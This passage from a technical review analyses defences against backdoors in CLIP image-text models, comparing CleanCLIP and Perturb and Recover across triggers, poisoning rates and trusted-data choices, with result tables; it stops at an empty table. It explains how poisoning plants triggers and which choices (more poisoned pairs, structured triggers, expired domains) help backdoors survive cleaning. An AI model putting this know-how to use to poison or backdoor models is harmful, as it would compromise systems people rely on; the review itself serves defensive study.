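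Fine-tuning has to change the encoder, since the trigger still worked on a classifier trained on top of the frozen encoder. The repaired model is a classifier for a fixed list of classes. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether it could still match images to captions, so the method does not suit someone who needs text search or zero-shot classification.

### Captions from a different source

Most defenders don't have a clean sample of the data their model was trained on. OpenAI, for example, never published its 400 million pairs. Bansal and colleagues therefore also cleaned their CC3M models with 100,000 pairs from two other collections. MSCOCO contains photographs of everyday scenes captioned by paid annotators, and SBU Captions contains Flickr photographs captioned by their owners.

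| Cleaned with | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 19.1 / 99.9 | 18.3 / 99.5 | 18.8 / 99.2 | 19.3 / 83.6 | 18.9 / 95.5 |
| MSCOCO | 15.0 / 29.3 | 14.9 / 0 | 15.4 / 3.8 | 15.0 / 6.0 | 15.1 / 9.8 |
| SBU Captions | 15.1 / 2.5 | 15.0 / 19.7 | 15.3 / 5.4 | 15.1 / 0.04 | 15.1 / 6.9 |

The average attack success rates are close to the 7.2% achieved with CC3M, so cleaning with outside data can work. However, the results vary by trigger. Fine-tuning on MSCOCO removed the Blended backdoor completely but left BadNet with a 29% success rate, while SBU Captions did almost the reverse. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which may be partly chance because each result comes from a single run. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell from these results which dataset would work better.

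Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, from 18.9% to 15.1%, a relative drop of about a fifth. Bansal and colleagues understate this as a minor decline of 3% and attribute it to the difference between CC3M and the new datasets.

That may be only part of the reason. For these runs they used a learning rate of 0.0005, which is fifty times their default for cleaning and equal to the initial rate in pretraining, and they gave the self-supervised losses eight times their usual weight. MSCOCO and SBU Captions differ from each other, yet the resulting accuracies are within 0.2 points for every trigger. If the mismatch with CC3M were the main cause, the two datasets would probably do different amounts of damage. The aggressive settings, which the runs shared, seem at least as likely a cause. Cleaning with CC3M at the same settings would have shown how much of the damage is due to the data source.

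Fine-tuning can lower a model's accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. When Singh and colleagues ran PAR with CC3M pairs on OpenAI's original ResNet-50 model, which had no planted backdoor, its accuracy dropped from 59.6% to 54.3%. Part of that drop comes from PAR's deliberate perturbation of the model, and part presumably comes from replacing OpenAI's much broader data with CC3M. A defender who cleans a model just in case should expect to lose about as much accuracy as one who cleans a model that really is backdoored.

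### Does synthetic data clean better?

Collecting 250,000 real pairs and making sure they are clean is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried synthetic pairs from the SynthCLIP dataset, whose images come from a text-to-image model. They used these pairs to clean a CLIP model with the BadNet-Stripes backdoor and a ViT-B/32 transformer as its image encoder.

The table includes PAR runs on real data with different thresholds. The threshold sets how far PAR pushes the embeddings, and a higher value cleans more aggressively. For retrieval, the first number is the share of images with a correct caption among the top five, and the second is the share of triggered images with the target among the top five.

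| Trusted data | Threshold | ImageNet | MSCOCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 59.8 / 99.1 | 72.5 / 98.9 |
| 250,000 real pairs | 2.15 | 54.4 / 50.1 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| 250,000 real pairs | 2.25 | 53.4 / 44.2 | 68.6 / 48.8 |
| 250,000 real pairs | 2.3 | 52.3 / 40.6 | 65.0 / 42.3 |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 2.15 | 50.0 / 15.9 | 71.0 / 22.6 |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 2.15 | 48.0 / 3.7 | 69.4 / 8.8 |

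At the same threshold, synthetic pairs cut the attack success rate on ImageNet from 50% to 16%, but they also lowered accuracy by 4.4 more points. They may be better at removing the backdoor, or they may just have changed the model more, in which case more aggressive cleaning with real data would have had the same effect.

The runs with higher thresholds allow a rough comparison between real and synthetic data. With real data, raising the threshold from 2.15 to 2.3 lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and the attack success rate by 9.5 points. If that ratio held, the attack success rate with real data would be about 30% when accuracy fell to 50%. Synthetic data reached 16%, so this estimate favours synthetic data.

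But the trade-off between accuracy and attack success may not stay linear. When Singh and colleagues raised CleanCLIP's learning rate on ResNet-50, using only real data, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 49.8% and attack success fell from 62.3% to 16.8%. That is almost the same result as synthetic data gave here. They also plot the whole trade-off for PAR on ResNet-50 with both kinds of data, and describe the curves as similar, with slightly lower accuracy for synthetic pairs. So for classification, most of synthetic data's apparent advantage is probably just the effect of more aggressive cleaning.

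For retrieval, however, fine-tuning on 250,000 synthetic pairs led to more correct retrievals and fewer successful attacks than fine-tuning on real pairs. No threshold that Singh and colleagues tried on real data came close. With a trigger that overlays the word "Watermarked" in red, the attack success rate was 45.4% with real pairs and 15.1% with synthetic ones, while correct retrieval stayed at 70.2% with either. They suspect that SynthCLIP's captions are better. CC3M's captions come from text that websites attach to their images, which often describes them loosely.

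People who use CLIP for image search might therefore prefer synthetic pairs even if real ones were available. For ImageNet-style classification, synthetic pairs would improve security but reduce accuracy, and more aggressive fine-tuning on real data could produce a similar tradeoff.

### What a few poisoned pairs do

Verma and colleagues tested how clean the trusted data has to be. They ran CleanCLIP on the models pretrained on 6 million pairs, 3,000 of them poisoned, using 100,000 fine-tuning pairs that included 5 or 10 poisoned ones. When the fine-tuning data was entirely clean, the model pretrained with the contrastive loss alone had reached an attack success rate of 5% or less without losing accuracy. With as few as five poisoned pairs, the models that kept their accuracy had attack success rates of about 30% to 50%.

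Fine-tuning worked less well on models that had also used self-supervised losses in pretraining. For the model trained on 6 million pairs, reducing the attack's success rate to 5% meant losing about 80% of the model's accuracy. For the one trained on CC3M, no setting brought the success rate below 90%.

Five poisoned pairs in 100,000 is a poisoning rate of 0.005%. That is a tenth of the rate in the pretraining data, but twice the rate at which 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M created a new backdoor with 95% success. Trusted data therefore needs to meet a stricter standard than being much cleaner than the pretraining data.

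The contrastive loss also makes any poisoned pairs left in the fine-tuning data most harmful when cleaning starts to work. While the backdoor is intact, triggered images already lie close to their false captions, so these pairs have a low loss and hardly affect training. As the backdoor weakens, their loss rises, and training on the same few pairs in every epoch pushes the model harder to restore the connection.

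PAR worked better with contaminated data in the one test that Singh and colleagues ran. They added 50 pairs with the Blended-Stripes trigger to their 250,000 clean pairs (0.02%). With this set, PAR reduced the attack success rate from 95.6% to 10.7%, which they present as effective cleaning. But that is still about a hundred times the 0.1% reached with the clean set, and accuracy was also lower, at 50.8% instead of 53.5%.

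The tests of PAR and CleanCLIP used different triggers, so we can't conclude that PAR tolerates more poison. Verma and colleagues tested CleanCLIP with a patch, while PAR was tested with Blended-Stripes, which it removes almost perfectly under good conditions. Nobody seems to have tried PAR with leftover poisoned pairs that use BadNet-Stripes, a trigger it struggles to remove even when the fine-tuning data is clean.

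### How to establish that a set is clean

A random sample of the original training data is unsuitable as the trusted dataset because it will probably contain poisoned pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, 100,000 random pairs contain about 50 poisoned ones. Even at 0.0025%, a sample of that size contains 2.5 on average, and the chance that it contains none is only about 8%.

Filtering the sample helps, but it has to be very thorough. The caption-matching filter described earlier would still leave about 18 of 50 BadNet pairs, though newer detectors are much better. A defender can also filter more strictly than someone preparing a pretraining set, because discarding half of a large pool does no harm if 100,000 good pairs remain.

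Inspecting the data by hand has limited use. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five poisoned pairs among 100,000, a person would have to look at about 45,000 of them. At five seconds each, that would take over 60 hours, which is possible but only helps if the person recognises the trigger. WaNet's slight warping is much harder to notice than a noise patch, and in a label-consistent attack the caption also matches the image.

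That leaves provenance, meaning where the files came from and who could have changed them. The research papers are not a good example to follow here. Bansal and colleagues first say they assume their copy of CC3M, downloaded in January 2022, is clean, but later describe their subset of it as verified, without saying how. Huang and colleagues have since found a backdoor in CC3M that nobody had planted.

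The safest image-caption pairs are photos that the defender's own organisation took and captioned. Public datasets distributed as image files, such as MSCOCO, are safer than those distributed as lists of web addresses, such as SBU Captions, because anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images at its addresses. If the publisher provides checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents), the defender can confirm that the download is unaltered, though not that the original was clean.

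It also helps if the trusted data comes from a source unrelated to the model's pretraining set. Leftover poisoned examples preserve a backdoor only if they have the same trigger and target, so a flawed dataset from an unrelated source might introduce a new problem but is unlikely to reinforce the old one. Synthetic data has this advantage too, as long as the image generator did not learn from the same poisoned pages. Triggers that resemble watermarks are a particular concern because generators sometimes reproduce watermarks.

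### A working rule

A defender should prioritize the trusted data's provenance, then its size, then its similarity to the pretraining data. The defender should start with image-text pairs that have a known history and are independent of the pretraining data, and collect at least 100,000 of them, or 250,000 if possible. If there are too few of these pairs, synthetic pairs are a better way to fill the gap than unchecked web data. The defender should also measure accuracy on the model's intended task before and after cleaning, because ImageNet and retrieval scores can move in opposite directions.

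The order is based on how much harm each problem did. An unfamiliar source reduced the model's accuracy by at most a fifth, and probably by less at gentler settings. When the set was too small, BadNet still worked half the time. Five bad pairs were enough to bring back an attack that cleaning had otherwise removed, and no accuracy test would have revealed it.

The numbers in this rule are rough because they come from a few triggers and mostly single runs, on models that were either small or backdoored by brief fine-tuning. No one has tested mixtures of real and synthetic pairs. The rule also applies only to fine-tuning the whole model without knowing the trigger. Methods that first reconstruct the trigger are designed to need much less data. Even after PAR with 250,000 clean pairs, the BadNet-Stripes backdoor still worked 42% of the time, so a defender who follows the rule still has to check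 the result.

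## How the model was pretrained and poisoned, and what that does to cleaning

The same trusted data and settings can clean one CLIP model and fail on another. The outcome depends partly on which losses the developers used in pretraining, how many poisoned pairs were in the data, and whether the attacker planted the backdoor during pretraining or added it to a finished model.

Some developers pretrain CLIP-like models with losses besides the contrastive loss, and this matters for cleaning. SLIP, a 2022 method, adds a self-supervised loss to improve accuracy. CleanCLIP relies on the same kind of loss to remove backdoors, so a model pretrained this way has already been trained on a similar objective, using data that contained the trigger.

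### The experiment

Verma and colleagues pretrained pairs of models on the same poisoned data. One model in each pair used only the contrastive loss, and the other added self-supervised losses on images and on text. The main models had a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained from scratch for up to 64 epochs on either CC3M or CC6M, a set of 6 million pairs taken from Conceptual Captions 12M. The trigger was the usual BadNet patch, with "banana" as the target. They poisoned 0.05% of each dataset, or 1,500 pairs in CC3M and 3,000 in CC6M.

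They then ran CleanCLIP on each model for 20 epochs with 100,000 clean pairs, repeating the run with many learning rates. They measured accuracy and attack success rate after every epoch. They counted a checkpoint as cleaned if its attack success rate was 5% or less, and reported the most accurate one that met this threshold. They considered cleaning successful if that checkpoint was about as accurate as the poisoned model.

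The search was more thorough for the models that turned out to be difficult. On CC6M, it tried 12 learning rates for the contrastive-only model and 23 for the two-loss model, giving 240 and 460 candidates respectively. Any bias in the search would therefore have favoured the two-loss model.

### What cleaning cost

The table shows accuracy and attack success rate before cleaning, and the best accuracy after cleaning with an attack success rate of 5% or less. All values are percentages. Those marked "about" are calculated from the relative changes that Verma and colleagues report.

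| Model and attack | Losses in poisoned training | Before (accuracy / attack success) | Accuracy after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, BadNet | Contrastive | 16.00 / 99.88 | 16.49 | +3% |
| CC3M, BadNet | Both | 17.04 / 99.03 | 14.16 | −17% |
| CC6M, BadNet | Contrastive | 23.76 / 99.98 | 24.04 | +1% |
| CC6M, BadNet | Both | 23.86 / 99.45 | 13.05 | −45% |
| CC6M, label-consistent | Contrastive | 22.96 / 88.27 | about 25.3 | +10% |
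| CC6M, label-consistent | Both | 23.09 / 88.01 | about 19.4 | −16% |
| OpenAI model, BadNet added by fine-tuning | Contrastive | 60.30 / 99.20 | about 50 | −17% |
| OpenAI model, BadNet added by fine-tuning | Both | 59.81 / 90.24 | about 40 | −33% |

On CC3M and CC6M, CleanCLIP removed the backdoor from the contrastive-only models without lowering their accuracy. It could also reduce the attack success rate of the two-loss models to 5%, but only if they lost between a sixth and almost half of their accuracy. Further fine-tuning of these models sometimes raised the attack success rate again, which makes it hard for a defender to know when to stop.

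Verma and colleagues also trained a pair of models on CC6M with a vision transformer as the image encoder. During cleaning, the two-loss model lost 41% of its accuracy and the contrastive-only model lost 30%. So a model pretrained with the contrastive loss alone is not always easy to clean. This matters because many public CLIP models use vision transformers.

Each condition seems to have been tested with only one trained model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The finding that the two-loss model lost more accuracy is more reliable, because it held in all five comparisons, which covered two attacks, two kinds of encoder and two ways of planting the backdoor.

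### Is the cleaning loss already too low to help?

One possible explanation is that a model trained for dozens of epochs on the self-supervised loss would already have a low loss on the trusted data, so fine-tuning with the same loss would produce only weak corrections.

Verma and colleagues did not report the loss at the start of cleaning, so the premise is still a conjecture. They tested a related idea, that CleanCLIP fails because it uses the same objective as pretraining, by adding a third loss that the CC6M two-loss model had not been trained with. They assigned each trusted image to one of 1,000 groups, then trained the image encoder and a new linear classifier on top of it to predict the group.

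In one version, they formed the groups by clustering the embeddings from the model's own image encoder. In the other, they used the classifications of SigLIP, a much stronger CLIP-like model with 83% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They describe the second version as cheating, since a defender with only the suspect model could not do it, but it shows roughly the best result this approach could achieve. Neither version removed the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy.

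They conclude that a shared objective is not the main problem. The experiment is evidence against the idea that any unfamiliar loss will dislodge a backdoor. However, it kept the two familiar losses and added a clustering task, much of which the new classifier could have learned without large changes to the encoder. Measuring the losses before cleaning, or replacing the self-supervised losses, would have been a more direct test.

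The accuracy figures are better evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, because a model that loses 45% of its accuracy has changed a great deal. The optimiser, AdamW, also scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so weak gradients do not necessarily mean small steps. If the low-loss idea is right, the problem is probably that the updates lack a consistent direction that removes the backdoor without damaging the rest of the model.

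### Other attempts to clean the two-loss model

Several of Verma and colleagues' other experiments tested whether more disruption or more training would be enough. All of them used the two-loss model pretrained on CC6M:

- **Regularisation:** they added a penalty on large weights, with nine penalty strengths and eight learning rates.
- **Shrink and perturb:** they multiplied the weights by a factor of up to 1, added random noise, and then ran CleanCLIP. They started from the most accurate noisy model whose attack success rate was already below 15%.
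- **More weight on the self-supervised losses:** they tried 2, 4, 6 and 8 times the usual weight.
- **More trusted data:** they doubled the set to 200,000 pairs.
- **Longer cleaning:** they trained for up to 100 epochs instead of 20.

None of these met their standard of a low attack success rate at the original accuracy, but longer cleaning reduced the loss of accuracy considerably, from 45% to about 24%. Some of this improvement may come from having five times as many checkpoints per learning rate to choose from. Still, it suggests that 20 epochs were too few for this model and that "cannot be cleaned" is too strong a description of it.

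Surprisingly, lowering attack success to 5% with 200,000 pairs reduced accuracy by about 90%, twice the loss with 100,000 pairs. This is probably because the search was coarser. It tried only one learning rate between 3e-5 and 1e-3, while the original search tried ten. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether more data helps, but it shows how much the measured accuracy loss depends on finding the right learning rate.

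### Was the backdoor stronger to begin with?

Verma and colleagues attribute the difficulty of removing the backdoor from two-loss models to the objective planting it more strongly. Their measurements before cleaning do not show this, since the two-loss model had the lower attack success rate in all four pairs with reported figures. Rates near 100% cannot show how strongly a backdoor is planted, but the label-consistent rates were well below that limit and still nearly equal, at 88.3% and 88.0%. Without a separate measure of strength, "stronger" means little more than "harder to remove", which is the result that needs explaining.

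During pretraining, the encoder may learn from the self-supervised image loss to recognise the trigger even after rotations and colour changes. The altered copy of a poisoned image usually still contains the trigger, and the loss pulls the embeddings of the original and the copy together. CleanCLIP would then be using alterations that already fail to disrupt the backdoor. Nobody has tested this, but one could test it by cleaning models pretrained with this loss with alterations that pretraining did not include, such as covering random parts of the image.

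### The claim about "stronger" objectives

In the journal abstract, Verma and colleagues claim more broadly that backdoors are harder to remove from models pretrained with stronger objectives, meaning ones that lead to higher zero-shot accuracy. They compared only two objectives, so the evidence is thin.

Higher accuracy cannot explain the results in the main comparisons, because Verma and colleagues deliberately chose checkpoints with similar accuracy, such as 23.76% and 23.86% on CC6M. Two-loss pretraining eventually produced more accurate models, but matching the checkpoints makes the comparison fairer and removes the higher accuracy that "stronger" refers to. The models still differed in their losses and batch sizes. The contrastive-only models trained in batches of 256 and the two-loss models in batches of 128, so the two-loss models received twice as many weight updates per epoch and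 had fewer wrong captions to compare with each image.

Adding self-supervised losses does not always improve accuracy. When Bansal and colleagues added them to poisoned pretraining on CC3M, accuracy fell for three of the four attacks, for example from 19.1% to 16.6% with BadNet. The objective with the added losses was therefore the weaker one by the abstract's definition.

A proper test of the broad claim would include objectives that improve accuracy by other means. SigLIP is an obvious candidate because it replaces the comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no classification of each image-caption pair. Verma and colleagues used a SigLIP model to label images but did not pretrain with its loss. The models they trained from scratch were also small by current standards, with accuracies of about 16% to 24%.

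The better-supported claim is that adding self-supervised losses when pretraining on poisoned data makes backdoors harder to remove with CleanCLIP, which uses the same losses. These results do not show whether the backdoors would also be harder to remove with a method that works differently.

Verma and colleagues advise developers who train on web data to use the contrastive loss alone, accepting slightly lower accuracy so that they can clean the model later. This is reasonable for developers who expect to rely on CleanCLIP, but those still choosing a pretraining loss also have the training data and can filter it to avoid planting the backdoor. The ViT result also means that using the contrastive loss alone would not guarantee that the model is easy to clean.

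For someone who already has a model, the finding is mainly a reason to check its documentation for the losses used in pretraining. OpenAI trained its CLIP models with only the contrastive loss. If the developers of another model added self-supervised losses, the defender should expect CleanCLIP to reduce accuracy more and should consider a different method.

### Self-supervision during pretraining is not a reliable defence

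In Bansal and colleagues' test on CC3M, adding self-supervised losses to pretraining stopped only one of four backdoor attacks, the label-consistent one, whose success rate fell from 83.6% to 0.01%. That limited protection may not compensate for making the model harder to clean.

This exception did not hold in Verma and colleagues' experiments. Their two-loss model learned a label-consistent backdoor on CC6M with 88% attack success, about the same as the contrastive-only model. Both teams used a patch, the "banana" target and a poisoning rate of 0.05%, but Verma and colleagues used twice as much data, twice as many poisoned pairs and twice the initial learning rate. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Self-supervised pretraining is therefore not a reliable defense even against this attack.

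### The number of poisoned pairs and the size of the pretraining set

A backdoor can work almost perfectly before cleaning whether the attacker used many poisoned pairs or few. The difference appears afterwards. Bansal and colleagues first varied the number of BadNet pairs in CC3M, and then kept 1,500 pairs and reduced the amount of pretraining data:

| Poisoned pairs | Pretraining pairs | Poisoning rate | Attack success before | After CleanCLIP |
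|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.3% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% | 3.7% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.9% | 7.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.9% | 10.9% |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 24.7% |

An attacker who expects someone to clean the model has a reason to use more poisoned pairs than the attack itself requires. Increasing the number from 75 to 1,500 raised attack success by less than 5 percentage points before cleaning, but roughly tripled the success rate that remained afterwards. However, using 1,500 pairs also gives a data filter more to find.

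The last row probably exaggerates the effect of pretraining size. Bansal and colleagues first say that the self-supervised losses in these runs had the same weight as in the top three rows, which was 8, but later say the weight was 1. They report that with a weight of 8, the model trained on 500,000 pairs ended at 14% instead of 24.7%. The 7.7% for 3 million pairs matches their run with a weight of 8, whereas their main test, with a weight of 1, gave 10.5%. A like-for-like comparison is therefore either 14% against 7.7% (weight 8) or 24.7% against 10.5% (weight 1). In both cases, the smaller pretraining set left about twice as much of the backdoor.

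Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the higher poisoning rate. The numbers are compatible with that, since a twentyfold increase in the rate tripled the remaining attack success in one experiment, and a sixfold increase doubled it in the other. But a model pretrained on 500,000 pairs also goes through a sixth as many training steps and presumably learns less about ordinary images, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effects of those differences.

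Neither factor mattered when the image encoder was instead fine-tuned on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. The attack success rate was at most 0.24% in every case. The number of poisoned pairs may therefore be unimportant for a defender who only needs a classifier, at least with this trigger.

### Backdoors added to a finished model

Most of the backdoors covered so far in this section came from data that was poisoned from the start of pretraining. Bansal and colleagues also added a backdoor to a finished model, OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, by fine-tuning it for five epochs on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of which contained the BadNet trigger. This took 2.5 million pairs, counting repeats, which is less than 1% of one pass through OpenAI's 400 million pretraining pairs. CleanCLIP then reduced attack success from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

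Accuracy fell slightly, but the trigger still worked on about one image in six. Bansal and colleagues fairly describe this as a reduced impact, but it would not meet Verma and colleagues' 5% threshold.

Verma and colleagues also started from an OpenAI checkpoint, but poisoned it much more thoroughly, with up to 64 epochs on CC6M at a low learning rate. They tried 69 learning rates to clean the contrastive-only version, and the best result at 5% attack success had only about 50% accuracy. In Xun and colleagues' BadNet test, CleanCLIP reduced attack success to 1.9%, but accuracy fell from 59% to 53%. The three experiments used different settings, but they suggest that removing most of a late backdoor from a strong model lowers accuracy by roughly 6 to 10 points, and that a smaller drop in accuracy leaves more of the backdoor.

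These results don't settle whether a backdoor added by brief fine-tuning is easier to remove than one present from the start of training. The small ResNet-50 models, which were poisoned from the start, lost no accuracy when cleaned, while the OpenAI models, which were poisoned by fine-tuning, did. But some of that loss probably has nothing to do with the backdoor, because fine-tuning on a narrower dataset can harm a strong model even when it is clean. The small models had been trained only on similar data and had less to lose.

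### What late poisoning leaves untested

Most results on large CLIP models come from late poisoning, because few research groups can afford to pretrain a large model just to backdoor it. The experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Xun and colleagues also use late poisoning.

These experiments match the case of an attacker who tampers with a released model and re-uploads it well, but the defender can often download the original instead. The results are more useful to someone who fine-tuned a public model on their own data and later discovered that the data was poisoned.

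Experiments that poison a finished model are much weaker evidence about an attacker who buys expired domains and poisons a web dataset before anyone trains on it. A large model would be exposed to the trigger throughout pretraining, at high learning rates, while still forming its basic visual features. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, each poisoned pair appeared 64 times when they poisoned the pretraining data and five times when they poisoned the finished model. The initial learning rate was 500 times higher in pretraining. Any of these differences could make a backdoor from pretraining harder to remove. But a real attacker might achieve a much lower poisoning rate than the 0.3% used in the fine-tuning attack, which could make the backdoor easier to remove.

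The direct evidence on early poisoning comes from models trained on 6 million pairs or fewer. Even among these models, the drop in accuracy from cleaning ranged from zero for a ResNet-50 to 30% for a vision transformer with the same loss function. Extrapolating from these results to a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs would be risky.

A smaller experiment could at least isolate the effect of timing. Researchers could pretrain two identical models on CC3M, one with poisoned pairs throughout and one with poisoned pairs only in the last few epochs. They would adjust the number of poisoned pairs until both backdoors worked equally well, then clean both models in the same way. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison, although many laboratories could afford to train models of this size.

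## Structured triggers and the Perturb and Recover method

If CleanCLIP removes backdoors by making the image encoder ignore AutoAugment's changes, it should do worse against triggers that don't resemble those changes. Singh and colleagues tested this in a 2024 preprint, which appeared in the Findings track of the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They made triggers from simple shapes instead of random noise, found that several still worked after CleanCLIP, and proposed Perturb and Recover (PAR) as an alternative.

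### Triggers made of stripes, triangles and text

Singh and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's models by fine-tuning them for five epochs on 400,000 CC3M pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned. They kept the two standard formats, BadNet's small patch and Blended's overlay on the whole image, but replaced the noise:

- BadNet-Stripes: a 16 × 16 patch of one-pixel stripes in eight possible colours, the ones where red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off.
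- Blended-Stripes: the same kind of stripes over the whole image, in a mix of 97% image and 3% stripes.
- Blended-Triangles: low-contrast triangles with 14-pixel sides, at a weight of 15%.
- Blended-Text: the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red letters.

After CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs, the attack success rate on the ResNet-50 model was 14.5% for the random-noise BadNet trigger and 62.3% for BadNet-Stripes. For the overlays, it was 19.5% with random noise, 61.8% with stripes, 48.7% with triangles and 42.4% with text. Accuracy was about 53% in every case, so greater damage from cleaning does not explain why the noise triggers were easier to remove.

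An attacker can make such triggers without access to the model, which BadCLIP's optimised patch requires. But structured triggers do not always survive CleanCLIP. In a model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, the attack success rate after cleaning was 15.2% for Blended-Stripes and 91.4% for Blended-Triangles. The rate also varied with the target label, and for BadNet-Stripes on ResNet-50 it was 37.7% with "refrigerator" as the target and 72.9% with "strawberry". In Xun and colleagues' more aggressive fine-tuning, CleanCLIP also removed most of the SIG backdoor, whose trigger is another pattern of stripes.

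### Is noise among the augmentations?

Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP handles noise triggers well because AutoAugment includes random noise.

AutoAugment does not add noise, however. *AutoAugment* searches over 16 operations, 14 of which change an image's geometry, colour, contrast or sharpness. The other two are Cutout, which blanks out a square, and SamplePairing, which mixes in another image. Bansal and colleagues used PyTorch's implementation, which omits Cutout and SamplePairing (*Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment*). Its default policy consists mostly of colour changes, and only 7 of its 25 combinations include a rotation or a shear.

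AutoAugment does alter stripes. Seven of its default combinations include solarising, which inverts colour values above a threshold. Every value in a BadNet-Stripes patch is either zero or the maximum, so solarising would turn the whole patch black.

A control experiment gives better support for the broader criticism. Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations and cleaned two of the ResNet-50 models again:

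| Trigger | Standard augmentations | Stripes added |
|---|---|---|
| Blended-Stripes | 53.1 / 61.8 | 53.3 / 0.1 |
| Blended-Text | 53.3 / 42.4 | 52.9 / 34.6 |

(The cells give clean accuracy / attack success rate in percent, here and in the tables below unless stated otherwise.)

Adding the right pattern removed the stripes backdoor without reducing accuracy, but it helped little against the text backdoor. A defender who does not know the trigger therefore cannot expect one guessed pattern to protect against other triggers.

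The control shows that covering a trigger in the augmentations is enough to remove it, but not why CleanCLIP also removes noise triggers that its augmentations don't cover. Perhaps recognising one fixed noise pattern depends on finely tuned weights that almost any further training disturbs, while an image encoder already has robust detectors for stripes and letters that a backdoor can use. A simple test would be to fine-tune models with noise triggers and models with structured triggers using the contrastive loss alone, at the same learning rate.

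### How PAR works

PAR's perturbation does not depend on resembling the trigger. It uses a frozen copy of the poisoned model as a reference and penalises the model in training for staying close to it:

1. Load the poisoned model twice. One copy will train and the other never changes.
2. Embed a batch of trusted images and captions with both copies.
3. Calculate the average squared distance between the new and old embeddings, separately for images and captions.
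4. Subtract these distances from the contrastive loss, so that moving away from the old embeddings lowers the total.
5. Once an average exceeds a threshold τ, drop it from the loss for that batch. When both have exceeded it, only the contrastive loss remains, and training restores the match between images and captions.

Writing $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the new image and caption embeddings and $u_i^P$ and $v_i^P$ for those of the poisoned copy, the distances are

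$$
S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert u_i-u_i^P\rVert^2
\qquad
S_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert v_i-v_i^P\rVert^2
$$

and the full loss is

$$
L_{\text{PAR}} = L - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{image}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{image}} + \mathbb{1}[S_{\text{text}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{text}}\Big)
$$

Here $L$ is the contrastive loss, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This τ is a distance, not the temperature in the contrastive loss.

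Singh and colleagues use τ = 2.15 by default. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the perturbation stops when the mean cosine between new and old embeddings falls below

$$
1 - \frac{2.15}{2} = -0.075
$$

That corresponds to an angle of about 94°, on average, between a photograph's old and new embeddings. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the old embedding is almost no help in predicting the new one.

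This drastic change does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Suppose training reversed the sign of every image and caption embedding. Each would then be at the maximum squared distance of 4 from its old position, but the cosine between any image and any caption would be the same as before. The model would satisfy PAR's threshold and still match triggered images to bananas. Any rotation applied to both encoders' embeddings would also preserve these cosines. Singh and colleagues assume that a large enough perturbation destroys the backdoor, but this is true only if training disrupts the embeddings more than a shared rotation does.

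### What happens during training

The training curves suggest that the perturbation does more than rotate the image and text embeddings together. A shared rotation would leave the contrastive loss unchanged, but in the Blended-Text model the loss rises steeply at the start, as the perturbation disrupts the match between images and captions. The attack success rate falls at the same time. Once the distances reach the threshold, the contrastive loss falls too, while attack success continues to decline. Occasionally a batch drops back below the threshold, which switches the perturbation on again and keeps the model from drifting back towards its poisoned state.

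The learning rate starts high, at 3e-5, to move the weights away quickly. It falls linearly to 3e-6 over the first five of ten epochs, then follows a cosine curve to almost zero over the last five. With 250,000 pairs and a batch size of 2,048, the repair takes about 1,220 steps.

Singh and colleagues calculate that both PAR and CleanCLIP need 1.5 times as much computation per pair as ordinary CLIP training. But they ran PAR for ten epochs and CleanCLIP for five, so PAR used about twice as much computation in total. When they ran CleanCLIP for ten epochs against BadNet-Stripes, the attack's success rate fell from 62.3% to 33.0% and the model's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 49.7%.

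PAR also uses two mild augmentations. Each image has a 50% chance of receiving Gaussian noise and a 50% chance of losing a square that covers 0.5% to 1% of its area, which is about the size of a BadNet patch or slightly larger.

### Results on the two main models

Singh and colleagues tuned all the methods on the ResNet-50 model with BadNet-Stripes and used the same settings for the other triggers and for ViT-B/32. They chose PAR's threshold so that its accuracy on the tuning model would match CleanCLIP's, which makes the attack success rates easier to compare. These are the results for ResNet-50:

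| Trigger | No cleaning | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (noise) | 57.5 / 99.2 | 47.4 / 75.1 | 53.0 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 6.3 |
| BadNet-Stripes | 57.6 / 99.8 | 48.2 / 82.0 | 53.0 / 62.3 | 53.0 / 42.4 |
| Blended (noise) | 57.7 / 99.4 | 47.9 / 1.5 | 53.4 / 19.5 | 53.6 / 0.0 |
| Blended-Stripes | 57.6 / 95.6 | 47.9 / 7.0 | 53.1 / 61.8 | 53.5 / 0.1 |
| Blended-Triangles | 57.4 / 85.7 | 47.2 / 37.1 | 52.9 / 48.7 | 52.9 / 10.3 |
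| Blended-Text | 56.9 / 95.6 | 47.2 / 59.1 | 53.3 / 42.4 | 53.4 / 18.1 |
| WaNet | 57.7 / 99.2 | 47.2 / 2.0 | 52.9 / 0.0 | 54.4 / 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | 58.6 / 98.8 | – | 53.8 / 40.1 | 53.4 / 30.4 |

And for ViT-B/32:

| Trigger | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
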